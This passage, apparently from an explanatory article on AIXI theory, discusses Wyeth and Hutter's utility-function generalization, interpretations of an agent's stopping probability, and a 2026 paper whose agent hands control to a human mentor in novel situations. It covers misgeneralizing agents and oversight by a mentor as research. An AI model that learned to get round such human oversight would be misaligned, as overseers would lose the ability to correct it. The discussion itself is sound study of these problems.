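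In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a forum post about the work, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation has not been sufficiently justified. He sees the computability result as one line of evidence that pessimism in the face of ignorance may be natural, but says the implications need further study. He describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes a different interpretation, in which the probability of stopping is a universal measure of novelty, or of the risk that the agent generalizes wrongly. In a new situation, the agent may optimize for the wrong model of the world, or the reward may no longer match what people intended. The paper's agent sometimes hands control to a mentor. Over the first $T$ steps, the number it spends exploring under the mentor grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\log T$, and it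 hands over only a constant number of further steps for safety. If missing probability tracks novelty, which Wyeth and Hutter's theorems do not establish, the pessimistic rule would steer an agent away from situations in which its goal is least reliable.

A mixture containing only environments that never stop would make all these interpretations unnecessary. Wyeth's August 2026 post *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* discusses this subject.

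### Where the utility function comes from

Wyeth and Hutter's theory allows any continuous utility function, but the designer still has to provide one in advance, as a rule that scores every possible history. Continuity and computability rule out some candidates, but discounted counts of delivered parcels and of broken parcels both satisfy these conditions. Wyeth writes in his post that he doubts it is easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful, and that the paper does not address this problem directly.

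The utility function in Wyeth and Hutter's generalization also takes only actions and percepts as input, so a fact that leaves no trace in the history, such as the state of a parcel in a box nobody opens, cannot affect the utility. In 2012, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* objected that an agent of this kind cannot optimize parts of the world it does not observe, and proposed scoring the programs in the mixture instead.
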